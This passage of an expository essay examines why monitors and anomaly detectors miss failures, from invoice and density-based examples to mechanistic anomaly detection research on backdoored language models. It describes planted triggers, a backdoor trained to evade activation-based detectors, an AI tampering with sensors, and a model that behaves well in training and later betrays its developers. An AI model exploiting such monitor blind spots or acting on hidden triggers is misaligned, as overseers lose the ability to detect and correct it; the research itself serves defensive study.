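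Engineers can make some assumptions explicit mechanically. Ladkin proposes a separate variable for what the sensors report about each condition in the outside world that a rule mentions. For the rule "unlock the reversers when the aircraft is on the ground", this exposes the assumption that the aircraft is on the ground exactly when the sensors report it. A monitor could compare that report with another instrument's reading. In Warsaw, the recorded height above the runway was between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds in which the reversers remained locked. A disagreement between the two instruments would have been a deviation, although it would not have proved which was right, since a reading of 2 feet can also mean that the aircraft is still flying.

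The same step helps the invoice company. Its three rules assume that each invoice leads to one payment, which a monitor could check by counting payments per invoice number. But once somebody has stated this assumption, they can add it to the rules. Monitoring assumptions is most useful when, as with the aborted landings, people break the assumption many times before anything bad happens.

The objections therefore reduce the blind spot without removing it. They also show that it is an exaggeration to say monitors cannot catch failures nobody anticipated. The rule about large payments caught the scanning fault that turned 940 euros into 94,000, and the warning about unlocked reversers caught the bounce in the middle of an aborted landing, though nobody had planned for either. A monitor catches an unanticipated failure only if the failure deviates from one of the monitor's expectations.

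## Does learning what is normal from data remove the blind spot?

A company that can't think of every harmful payment could train a detector on its payment records instead of writing rules. The detector learns what payments usually look like and flags those that look different. This can catch failures that nobody foresaw. For example, if each record includes the number of earlier payments for the same invoice, and that number was always zero, a second payment will stand out even though no rule mentions it.

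That is an advantage over three written rules. But a learned detector also accepts some set of observations *S*, and it misses every harmful payment whose observation falls inside *S*. Learning only changes how the company sets *S*. People still choose the records it learns from, the features that describe each payment and the measure of how unusual a payment is, and any of these choices can leave harmful payments inside *S*.

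The records alone do not determine *S*. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution, and the company wants to accept 95% of ordinary cases. The detector could flag values more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average, only values above 1.645, or only values within 0.063 of the average. All three rules have the same 5% false alarm rate, although the last looks absurd. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many sets accept the same share of ordinary cases. Many detectors choose among them by flagging the values with the lowest probability density.

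### Low density depends on the description

A density measures probability per unit of some scale, so it changes when the scale does. If *u* is an invertible function of *x*, then

*p*(*u*) = *p*(*x*) / |d*u*/d*x*|.

Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. If we replace a standard normal *x* with *u* = Φ(*x*), the share of the distribution below *x*, the density of *u* is the density of *x* divided by the slope of Φ at *x*. That slope is the normal density at *x*, so the density of *u* is always 1.

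| | Average case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Original value *x* | 0 | 4 |
| Density of *x* | 0.399 | 0.000134 |
| New value *u* = Φ(*x*) | 0.5 | 0.99997 |
| Density of *u* | 1 | 1 |

The average case is about 3,000 times as dense as the extreme one on the original scale, but the two are equally dense on the new scale, so no density threshold can separate them. The change loses no information, because *x* can be recovered from *u*. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can give every point any desired density. For example, a scale whose slope is the square of the normal density gives the average case a density of 2.5 and the extreme case a density of about 7,500, so the detector would flag the average case first.

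Ordinary choices of scale can also reverse a detector's ranking. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of a company's payments are normally distributed with a mean of 3, which corresponds to 1,000 euros, and a standard deviation of 0.5. A payment of 10 euros is then four standard deviations below the mean, and one of 10,000 euros is two above it. Suppose also that two detectors model the payments perfectly, one using logarithms and the other plain euros. With logarithms, the density at 10,000 euros is about 400 times the density at 10 euros, so the first detector ranks the smaller payment as more suspicious. In plain euros, the density at 10 euros is about 2.5 times the density at 10,000 euros, so the second detector ranks the larger payment as more suspicious.

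Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detectors rely on strong assumptions that their builders seldom state. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the ratio between the density of failures and the density of normal cases doesn't depend on the scale. But computing this ratio requires a model of the failures, which the company hoped to do without.

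Li and colleagues also give an example in which a worse model of normal data makes a better detector. Normal values have an average of 0, failures have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that models the normal values perfectly flags large deviations in both directions, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that places the normal average far too low flags only high values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The second detector does better because its error happens to reflect the fact that failures are usually high.

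### Choosing a test means choosing what it can detect

The company could compare whole batches of payments with the record using a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. People often use such a test when they have no particular failure in mind. But a distribution can change in infinitely many independent ways, or "directions". For example, amounts can rise on average, spread out, become lopsided or develop a bump around some value.

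Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has useful power only in a limited number of these directions. In all the others, it detects a change of moderate size hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. The proof starts from a fixed budget. Let α be the false alarm rate and *K* the size of a change relative to the random variation in the sample. For any set of independent directions,

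sum of (largest gap between detection rate and α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(*K*²) − 1).

With α = 5% and *K* = 2, the budget is about 2.55. A test built for one direction detects a change of this size 64% of the time and uses about 0.35 of the budget, so no test can do as well in more than seven directions at once. A test meant to cover 1,000 directions equally has a detection rate of at most about 10% in at least one of them, compared with the 5% that false alarms alone would give.

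The limit applies to changes that are small for the amount of data. Janssen notes that general-purpose tests typically detect any fixed change once the sample is large enough, so a company that can wait a year is in a better position than one that must decide this week. He calls the result unsurprising and advises finding out which changes a test favours before relying on it. One family of tests in *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences* works best on changes in the tails of a distribution but may have no power, even in large samples, against many small changes in the middle. Letting the data choose which changes a test favours does not remove the problem either. Janssen's later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (2003), points out that no adaptive test of this kind is superior overall.

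### What normal data can teach

A better learning algorithm might find the right features and the right measure by itself. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their learner receives only normal examples and must then separate normal inputs from OOD ones. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more examples, approaches the best achievable result for every combination of normal and OOD data under consideration.

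If normal and OOD inputs can overlap, as with the unobservable harms in the previous section, no such algorithm exists. Fang and colleagues proved that the task can be impossible even when the two never overlap. In that case, for detectors built on standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs are finite in number, but there are usually far too many for this to help.

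The results are more encouraging under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues found that out-of-distribution detection is learnable for images when the out-of-distribution images clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, because OOD detectors often work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish two standards. Uniform learnability requires that a number of examples fixed in advance for a given accuracy be enough in every case. Non-uniform learnability lets this number depend on the case, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector. Several tasks that are impossible under the uniform standard are possible under the non-uniform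 one.

| What one may assume | Non-uniform standard | Uniform standard |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD inputs never overlap | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| They are also at least a known distance apart | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
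| They never overlap, and the normal region has no holes or dents | Impossible in general with two or more features | Impossible in general with two or more features |
| As in the row above, and the normal inputs also have a density | Possible | Impossible in general with two or more features |

The algorithm for the second row stores normal examples and accepts every input within the known distance of at least one of them. By assumption, no OOD input is that close to a normal example, so the algorithm never accepts one. With enough examples, it also accepts nearly all normal inputs.

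The first row shows why an assumption of this kind is necessary. In the family of cases behind the proof, the right rule is always "accept every number from 0 to 1 except one", and the learner can't tell from normal examples which number is the exception. A detector that accepts unseen numbers may accept the failure, and one that rejects them will also reject normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) for all cases without overlap. When α is 10%, this limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate from accepting everything. The same family of cases also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when the task is learnable.

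Garov and Chaudhuri therefore explain how detectors can succeed in practice, but their positive results all depend on assumptions about how normal and OOD data relate or how they are distributed. In the invoice example, the assumption of a known distance fails if the detector receives no data on earlier payments, but it can hold if the number of earlier payments is a feature. The company still has to know that this feature matters, or include so many features that this one is among them. Adding features also has drawbacks, as experiments on images show.

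### Uncertainty and distance as substitutes

Many OOD detectors reuse a network already trained to sort inputs into classes. Some measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the network is about the input's class. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement tests whether the input comes from a different source.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

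Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To measure how much information the networks' features contained, they trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both normal and OOD images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier made mistakes that no method using those features could avoid. On a difficult set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, the error was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data.

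Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the features that best separated one OOD collection from the normal images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one collection made the detector worse on others. This fits Janssen's theorem, since concentrating on one kind of difference reduces power against the rest.

The uncertainty-based detectors raised false alarms and also missed unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary photograph that contains several objects can produce high uncertainty, while an unfamiliar object can match one class so well that the network assigns it high confidence. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images on average across 14 networks. More data does not necessarily help, because some methods estimate uncertainty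 about a network's parameters, which shrinks as normal examples accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

Adding a class for "anything else" brought back the problem that a list can miss whatever isn't on it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

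These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed". They show large errors on inputs that resemble the training data, but the same researchers find that training on many more classes generally improves detection. Some of the missed OOD inputs may also be harmless. For example, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of inputs from a different collection for the same task, and it may well have answered many of them correctly.

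### A perfect detector of unusual inputs

In their 2022 experiments, Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every OOD image and accepted every normal one. They then counted how many of the network's errors it caught in 54 scenarios.

The perfect detector did best when the OOD images came from classes the network did not know, because every answer to such an image is wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median scenario. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

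The missed errors were on ordinary images, so their share of all errors depends on how common unusual inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images and on every image from an unknown class, and one image in a hundred belongs to such a class. In 10,000 images, the network would make 100 errors on images from unknown classes and about 624 on ordinary ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the first 100, or 14% of all errors.

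### When the record already contains the failure

The data used to learn what is normal can itself contain failures. Suppose the agent was already paying 3% of invoices twice when the company recorded its baseline. The recorded average then includes the duplicates, so a monitor finds no increase. If someone later fixes the bug, the number of payments falls, and a monitor that also checks for decreases may flag the fix as a deviation.

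In a clean record, the number of earlier payments would have exposed a duplicate, but now it is less useful too. A detector that flags any pattern found in fewer than 1% of recorded payments will accept the duplicates. It would still flag them if they made up only one payment in a thousand, so a little contamination doesn't always hide a failure.

Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, describe such a record as a mixture,

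*p*(record) = (1 − λ) *p*(normal) + λ *p*(anomalous),

where λ is the share of anomalies. The company observes only the left side, and without further assumptions many different pairs of normal and anomalous distributions could have produced it. A small, dense cluster could be a group of failures or a rare but legitimate kind of payment. A flexible model is particularly likely to learn such a cluster as normal. Duplicate payments from a single bug have a lot in common, so they probably form one.

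Pimentel and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed most of the zeros, assigned random wrong labels to the 600 or so that remained, and treated these as the anomalies, which made up 1.1% of the data. One detector learned to compress and reconstruct the images and flagged those it reconstructed badly. Of the 800 images it ranked most suspicious, only about 30 were zeros. A second detector, which compared each image with its label, found several hundred zeros but fewer than 500. When the anomalies were instead digits that a weak classifier had misclassified, the first detector did well and the second did worse.

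Feedback removed most of this difference. The researchers revealed the correct status of ten images at a time, as a human expert might, and retrained the detectors after each batch. Both versions then found nearly all the zeros within 800 checks. But the expert examines only what the detector ranks highest. In one run on pictures of clothing, the first 5,000 images that the reconstruction detector selected were all normal, so the feedback contained no example of a failure.

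Cleaning the record can help as well. Guérin and colleagues used a monitor that draws a box around the network's internal representations of its training data and rejects whatever falls outside. The network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images are often outliers that stretch the box. Removing them before building the monitor raised its average recall on the network's errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, and it depended on having correct labels. Similarly, the company can remove duplicates from its records only if it recognises them. An outside source, such as a supplier who returns an overpayment, could reveal the problem even if nobody had thought of it before.

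### A baseline that follows the failure

A clean baseline goes out of date as the company grows, so many monitors update theirs continuously. A simple method moves the baseline a fraction *w* of the way towards each new day's value:

new baseline = old baseline + *w* × (today's value − old baseline).

With *w* = 1/30, the baseline mostly reflects the past month or two. If the duplicate-payment bug starts suddenly, this baseline begins to absorb the extra payments at once. A cumulative test with a fixed baseline needs 34 days on average to raise an alarm, and by then about two-thirds of the difference between the payments and this baseline has disappeared.

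Slow drift is even harder to detect. If a value rises by *d* every day, this baseline settles at a constant distance of *d*/*w* behind it. If the daily number of duplicate payments grows by 0.05 each day, the baseline stays only 1.5 payments behind, which is a tenth of the normal daily variation. After a year, the agent makes about 18 duplicate payments a day and has made more than 3,300 in total, but each day still looks almost the same as the recent past.

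Keeping the original baseline alongside the moving one helps, because a comparison with last year would show the increase. But that comparison would also raise an alarm if the company had only gained customers. Monitoring the difference between payments and invoices separates the two explanations, but only because someone chose a quantity that the failure changes.

### The case for learned detectors

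The objections so far concern what a learned detector can guarantee. Its defenders can reply that real failures are seldom designed to look normal. A broken scanner, a wrong currency or an agent stuck in a loop usually produces something rare, which a detector can flag even if nobody described it in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have convenient properties that the theory's worst cases lack.

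How often this holds depends on the system. It did not hold for the software-repair agents described earlier, whose failed runs fit the usual sequence of steps about as well as the successful ones.

Detectors also work better when their builders know which conditions to prepare for, as the engineers of the weld monitor did. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* measured how much this knowledge helps by testing 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, such as blur, unknown classes and deliberate attacks. The researchers set each monitor's threshold in four ways: with ordinary images alone, or with ordinary images plus examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine.

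Thresholds worked best when set using ordinary images and examples of the threat the system would face. Examples of the other eight threats were a poor substitute. When the coming threat is unknown, the researchers recommend using ordinary images alone, because a mix of other threats spreads the scores too widely for a good threshold. They conclude that nobody should expect comparable performance against threats that are unknown when the threshold is set.

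A learned detector is therefore most useful alongside written rules, because the two can miss different problems. The detector can catch a double payment that no rule forbids, provided the company's records are clean and include earlier payments. If a fraudster has been in those records for years, the detector will probably accept the next payment to them, but the rule that allows only approved suppliers will stop it.

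## Can a detector inside the model catch what its outputs hide?

Suppose an AI agent that approves invoices receives a fraudulent one. The invoice comes from an approved supplier, has a valid number and is for a typical amount, but it contains a phrase that makes the agent's neural network approve it regardless of everything else. The payment would pass both the written rules and a detector trained on payment records, because nothing in its record distinguishes it from an honest payment. The network's internal activity might, since the network normally approves an invoice because it matches an order, and here it does so because of the phrase.

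Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internal activity to flag outputs that the model produced for a different reason than usual, even when the outputs look normal. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The detector only has to determine whether the usual reason applies, without identifying or explaining the new one.

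### The diamond and the cameras

In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault with several cameras, and an AI model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the model predicts only the camera images. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the cameras, the correct prediction is still an image of a diamond.

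Christiano starts from a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. The method then has two steps:

1. Find an explanation, π, of why the model predicts pictures of a diamond in these situations.
2. When the model predicts such pictures in a new situation, check whether π still applies.

Video frames of a diamond normally match because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but now because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not restore the usual explanation. A diamond usually stays the same because small disturbances can't alter it, whereas here someone caused a huge disturbance and arranged for the result to look identical. Christiano suggests that it may be impossible to steal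 the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that the diamond stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. The worry is that an AI system could hack every camera and heartbeat sensor, so that no measurement would reveal that people had died.

### How much do the usual reasons explain?

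In the general form, *f* is a function that turns an input into a number, such as the model's predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set, *f* varies around its average E[*f*]. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the same reasons that make *f* vary on the trusted set.

Suppose the invoice agent gives each invoice an approval score, which averages 60 on the trusted set. In that set, the score varies only with how well the invoice matches an order and how long the company has known the supplier. A new invoice scores 90, which is 30 points above average. If a good match accounts for 5 of those points and the supplier's history for 1, these two factors explain 6 of the 30 points, or 20%. The other 24 points come from something else, so the detector raises an alarm.

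This differs from searching for unusual inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, as with the invoice that contains the phrase, or an unusual input in the ordinary way. Xu gives the example of a model that learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them by the same method, the detector should not flag them.

### What counts as a reason

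The invoice example assumes that someone can divide the score into separate contributions. Real networks seldom divide so neatly, and ARC had no general definition of "reason" to replace this assumption.

ARC wanted to explain a model's predictions using only its inputs and its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, without relying on the fact that developers trained it to match reality. For a complex model, nobody expects to prove from the weights that a diamond present now will be present a minute later. ARC therefore looked for something weaker than a proof, which it calls a heuristic argument. Such an argument supports a conclusion, but further information can overturn it. Christiano wrote that ARC did not yet have "an adequate notion of 'explanation'", and that one purpose of the proposal was to motivate the search for one. He also mentioned a possible alternative, causal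 scrubbing, which is Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour.

Xu and Filan discussed an example in which a model checks the date before every action, behaves well before day 50 and attacks people from then on. If training ends on day 40, the model behaves well throughout training, but a good explanation of that behaviour has to mention that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do. But the same detector might flag a harmless model the first time it encounters the year 2024.

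A behaviour can also have many reasons, some of them bad, and we may not know which. Christiano handles this by assuming that the bad reasons together explain at most a small share ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. The detector checks every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of that behaviour, and raises an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain the new case.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 98% of trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 1.9% because a guard stops the thief, and in 0.1% because of an unidentified mechanism. With ε at 0.5%, a set of reasons can leave out the unidentified mechanism but not the guard. The detector therefore flags a new case that depends on the unidentified mechanism and accepts one that depends on the guard. The flag is a false alarm if the mechanism is a rare but effective lock.

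### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers have to build a model that sometimes produces its outputs for the wrong reason. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated stories along with measurements of what happened in them, and some of the measurements were false. In a trusted set of stories the measurements were all correct, and a detector had to find the false ones in the rest. Each story had several measurements because together they can give stronger evidence of tampering.

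Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used a similar design in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* to test whether a detector can recognise faulty reasoning. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. Each question contained a name, as in "Does Alice think that this city has more than a million inhabitants?" The models learned to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and to apply a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. The faulty rule often gives the right answer, so checking the answers would not reliably show which method a model had used.

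The trusted set contained only Alice-like questions from the easiest quarter of the data and used only four of the names. The test used questions from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. So a detector had to accept correct reasoning on harder questions with unfamiliar names and still flag the faulty rule.

Most of the detectors examined activations, the numbers a network computes in its internal layers. They measured how far each test question's activations lay from those of the trusted questions, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much altering part of the network's activity would change the answer. A third group estimated how much such alterations would disturb a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's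 answer from its activations.

In the online setting, a detector learned only from the trusted set, as a monitor would if it had to catch a failure the first time it happened. In the offline setting, it also received the unlabelled test questions and could look for patterns across them. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. The table gives average AUROC scores, with a dash where the researchers reported none.

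| Setting | Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Activations, likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Offline | Activations, mixture of two distributions | 0.778 | – |
| Online | Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
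| Online | Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Online | Probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Probe, Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Online | Sensitivity to rephrased questions | 0.506 | – |

An AUROC of 0.85 is far better than guessing but weak for a monitor. If the scores of faulty and non-faulty runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate catches about one faulty run in five. If one run in a thousand is faulty, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

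The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over the online detectors, then the best single online result.

| Task | Mistral: average (best) | Llama: average (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
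| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

With access to the test questions, quantum entropy did better on several of these tasks. For Mistral it reached 1.00 on populations and hemispheres and 0.98 on sentiment, but only 0.64 on the science questions. For Llama it reached 0.79 on sentiment.

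Some of Llama's low scores come from tasks where there was nothing to detect. Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, yet the published averages include them. The science questions were a poor test for both models, because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

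Even without the unlearned tasks, the detectors perform inconsistently across models. On five tasks that both models learned, the local outlier factor on activations averages 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. Most of that gap comes from the population questions, where it scores 0.99 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama. A user could not have predicted from the results that the detector would work on one model and nearly fail on the other.

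The number of names also affected the results. EleutherAI, the research group that ran both studies, had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test that used only the names "Alice" and "Bob". Every trusted example in that version contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by registering its absence. When Johnston and colleagues introduced many names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse, so part of the earlier success was probably name recognition.

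The experiment provides some support for Christiano's idea. On questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, the best offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, so the activations contained information that the answer did not. But even here, the detector may have responded to the type of name instead of the reasoning that followed from it.

Running several of these detectors together would add little. Across tasks and layers, the two activation-based methods' scores had a correlation of 0.97 on Mistral, so they mostly failed in the same places. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods could be useful where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready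 for high-stakes use.

### Changing the model to compare its reasons

Detectors that examine activations have another weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare outputs in a different way:

1. They make many slightly altered versions of the model by changing its weights a little at random.
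2. For each version, they record the loss, a measure of error, on every trusted example. They also record the loss on the new input, treating the original model's own output as the right answer.
3. They calculate how strongly the losses rise and fall together.

If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages one should also damage the other. In symbols, the score of a new input *x* with output *ŷ* is

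average over trusted examples *z* of Corr[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation runs over the altered weights *w*. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the output.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The planted behaviour was a hostile reply. The table shows AUROC scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

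| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography from which the model infers that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those on Alice and Bob, and the fixed-tag result also held on Llama 3.1 8B. The method also beat earlier defences on image classifiers, although detection was weak when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data. At that level, the best version that judges each image as it arrives averaged 0.63, on a scale where a useless defence scores 0.5.

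A planted backdoor may be easier to detect than a natural failure. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact, or normal testing would expose it. It therefore has to rely mainly on changes to the weights that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on, so its losses move independently. The argument does not apply to harmful outputs from the model's ordinary mechanisms.

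### Harmless novelty

David Matolcsi, who worked on the theory at ARC, doubts that a detector could separate tampering from harmless surprises. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines an AI guarding a diamond, with a trusted set in which nobody ever used nanobots. A robber later sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The AI has protected the diamond, but the reason it still appears on camera is very different from the usual one. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count camera tampering as anomalous and this defence as normal.

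Christiano had already pointed out that if the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the detector may flag a clever defence as readily as tampering. People at ARC disagreed about how often this would happen. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others expected one only in much stranger situations. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm to apply to these cases.

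Xu considers novelty manageable when new cases keep coming from the same source as the trusted set, because people can inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the set. With a million trusted examples, he expects a false alarm rate of about one in a million, but this is too optimistic if many harmless mechanisms are rare. If 1,000 of the million examples each used a mechanism found in no other example, a standard statistical estimate is that about one new case in 1,000 would use a mechanism missing from the set.

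ARC also studied a simpler problem, safe distillation, in which anomalies are clearly defined. Developers have a trusted model *T* that reasons slowly and a more capable model *U* that does the same tasks quickly. An anomaly is any case where *U* does something *T* would not, and the detector has to find such cases without taking the time to run *T*. This might be possible in principle, because *U* may contain all the information needed to predict *T*'s answer.

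Matolcsi doubts that a slow trusted model helps much in practice. Suppose the trusted model *T* is an exhaustive search of all possible chess moves and *U* is a strong chess program. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of *U* would correspond to steps of the search. If the models can use the internet, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about what is on the internet.

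### When the hidden aim is the usual reason

Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to gain from doing so later. During training, such a model's answers vary with what it believes to be true, because it has decided to be honest for now. When it turns against its developers, its answers vary with its strategy instead, and a detector could flag the change.

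Matolcsi instead describes such a model as always taking whatever action best serves its long-term power. On this description, the model betrays its developers for the same reason it previously behaved well.

Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in their level of detail. A detailed explanation includes the model's belief that it could not yet succeed, and that belief has changed by the time of the betrayal. Xu's date check works the same way. But the more detail an explanation includes, the more often something harmless contradicts it. Matolcsi accepts that some level of detail may expose the betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed there must be one.

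### Half-done tampering

To avoid flagging harmless novelty, ARC proposes accepting any reason for the diamond being safe, as long as the diamond appears on the sensors for the normal reason. This requires at least two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. On the trusted set they nearly always agree, because the diamond affects both. The diamond still causes both readings when it is protected in a new way, whereas tampering replaces it with two separate causes that happen to produce matching readings.

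This difference makes tampering fragile. Xu described an AI system that controls five levers. Levers 1 to 3 together build a wall that stops a robber, while levers 4 and 5 switch on the first and second sensors, respectively. Each lever costs a dollar to use, so a search for the cheapest successful plan will choose tampering with the sensors over building the wall. However, removing one lever from each plan affects the two plans differently.

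| Plan | Result of the full plan | Result with one lever removed |
|---|---|---|
| Levers 1, 2 and 3 | The diamond is safe, and both sensors report it. | The robber takes the diamond, and neither sensor reports it. |
| Levers 4 and 5 | The robber takes the diamond, but both sensors report it. | One sensor reports the diamond and the other doesn't. |

Incomplete tampering makes the sensors contradict each other, whereas an incomplete defence fails but leaves them in agreement. A detector could use a predictive model to forecast what the sensors would show after each part of a plan, and raise an alarm if any part leads to a contradiction. The detector wouldn't need to have seen walls or nanobots before.

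Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that may be useful in some cases, but he has doubts. Nobody knows how to apply it when the AI's plan is in a form people can't read, and he sees little connection with the rest of ARC's theory. The number of partial plans also grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 30 separate actions has more than a billion. This worries him less, because an efficient search might find a contradiction without trying every combination.

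His other two doubts concern cases where the test gives the wrong answer. An AI system could hire people to tamper with the sensors. Removing part of that plan probably means that nobody gets hired, so all the sensors show that the diamond is gone and the test misses the tampering. ARC hoped to handle this by removing parts of the explanation instead of the plan, such as the fact that the hired people reach the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work, because an explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and nobody can say what the sensors would show without that fact.

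The opposite error occurs when a robber attacks the sensors and the AI defends them. If half of the AI's actions are removed, the robber takes over half of the cameras and the readings contradict each other, so the detector flags an honest defence. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

### ARC's programme in 2026

In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome of this research was "that we just get nothing". By mid-2026, ARC was working mostly on other things. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that has mostly been set aside. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

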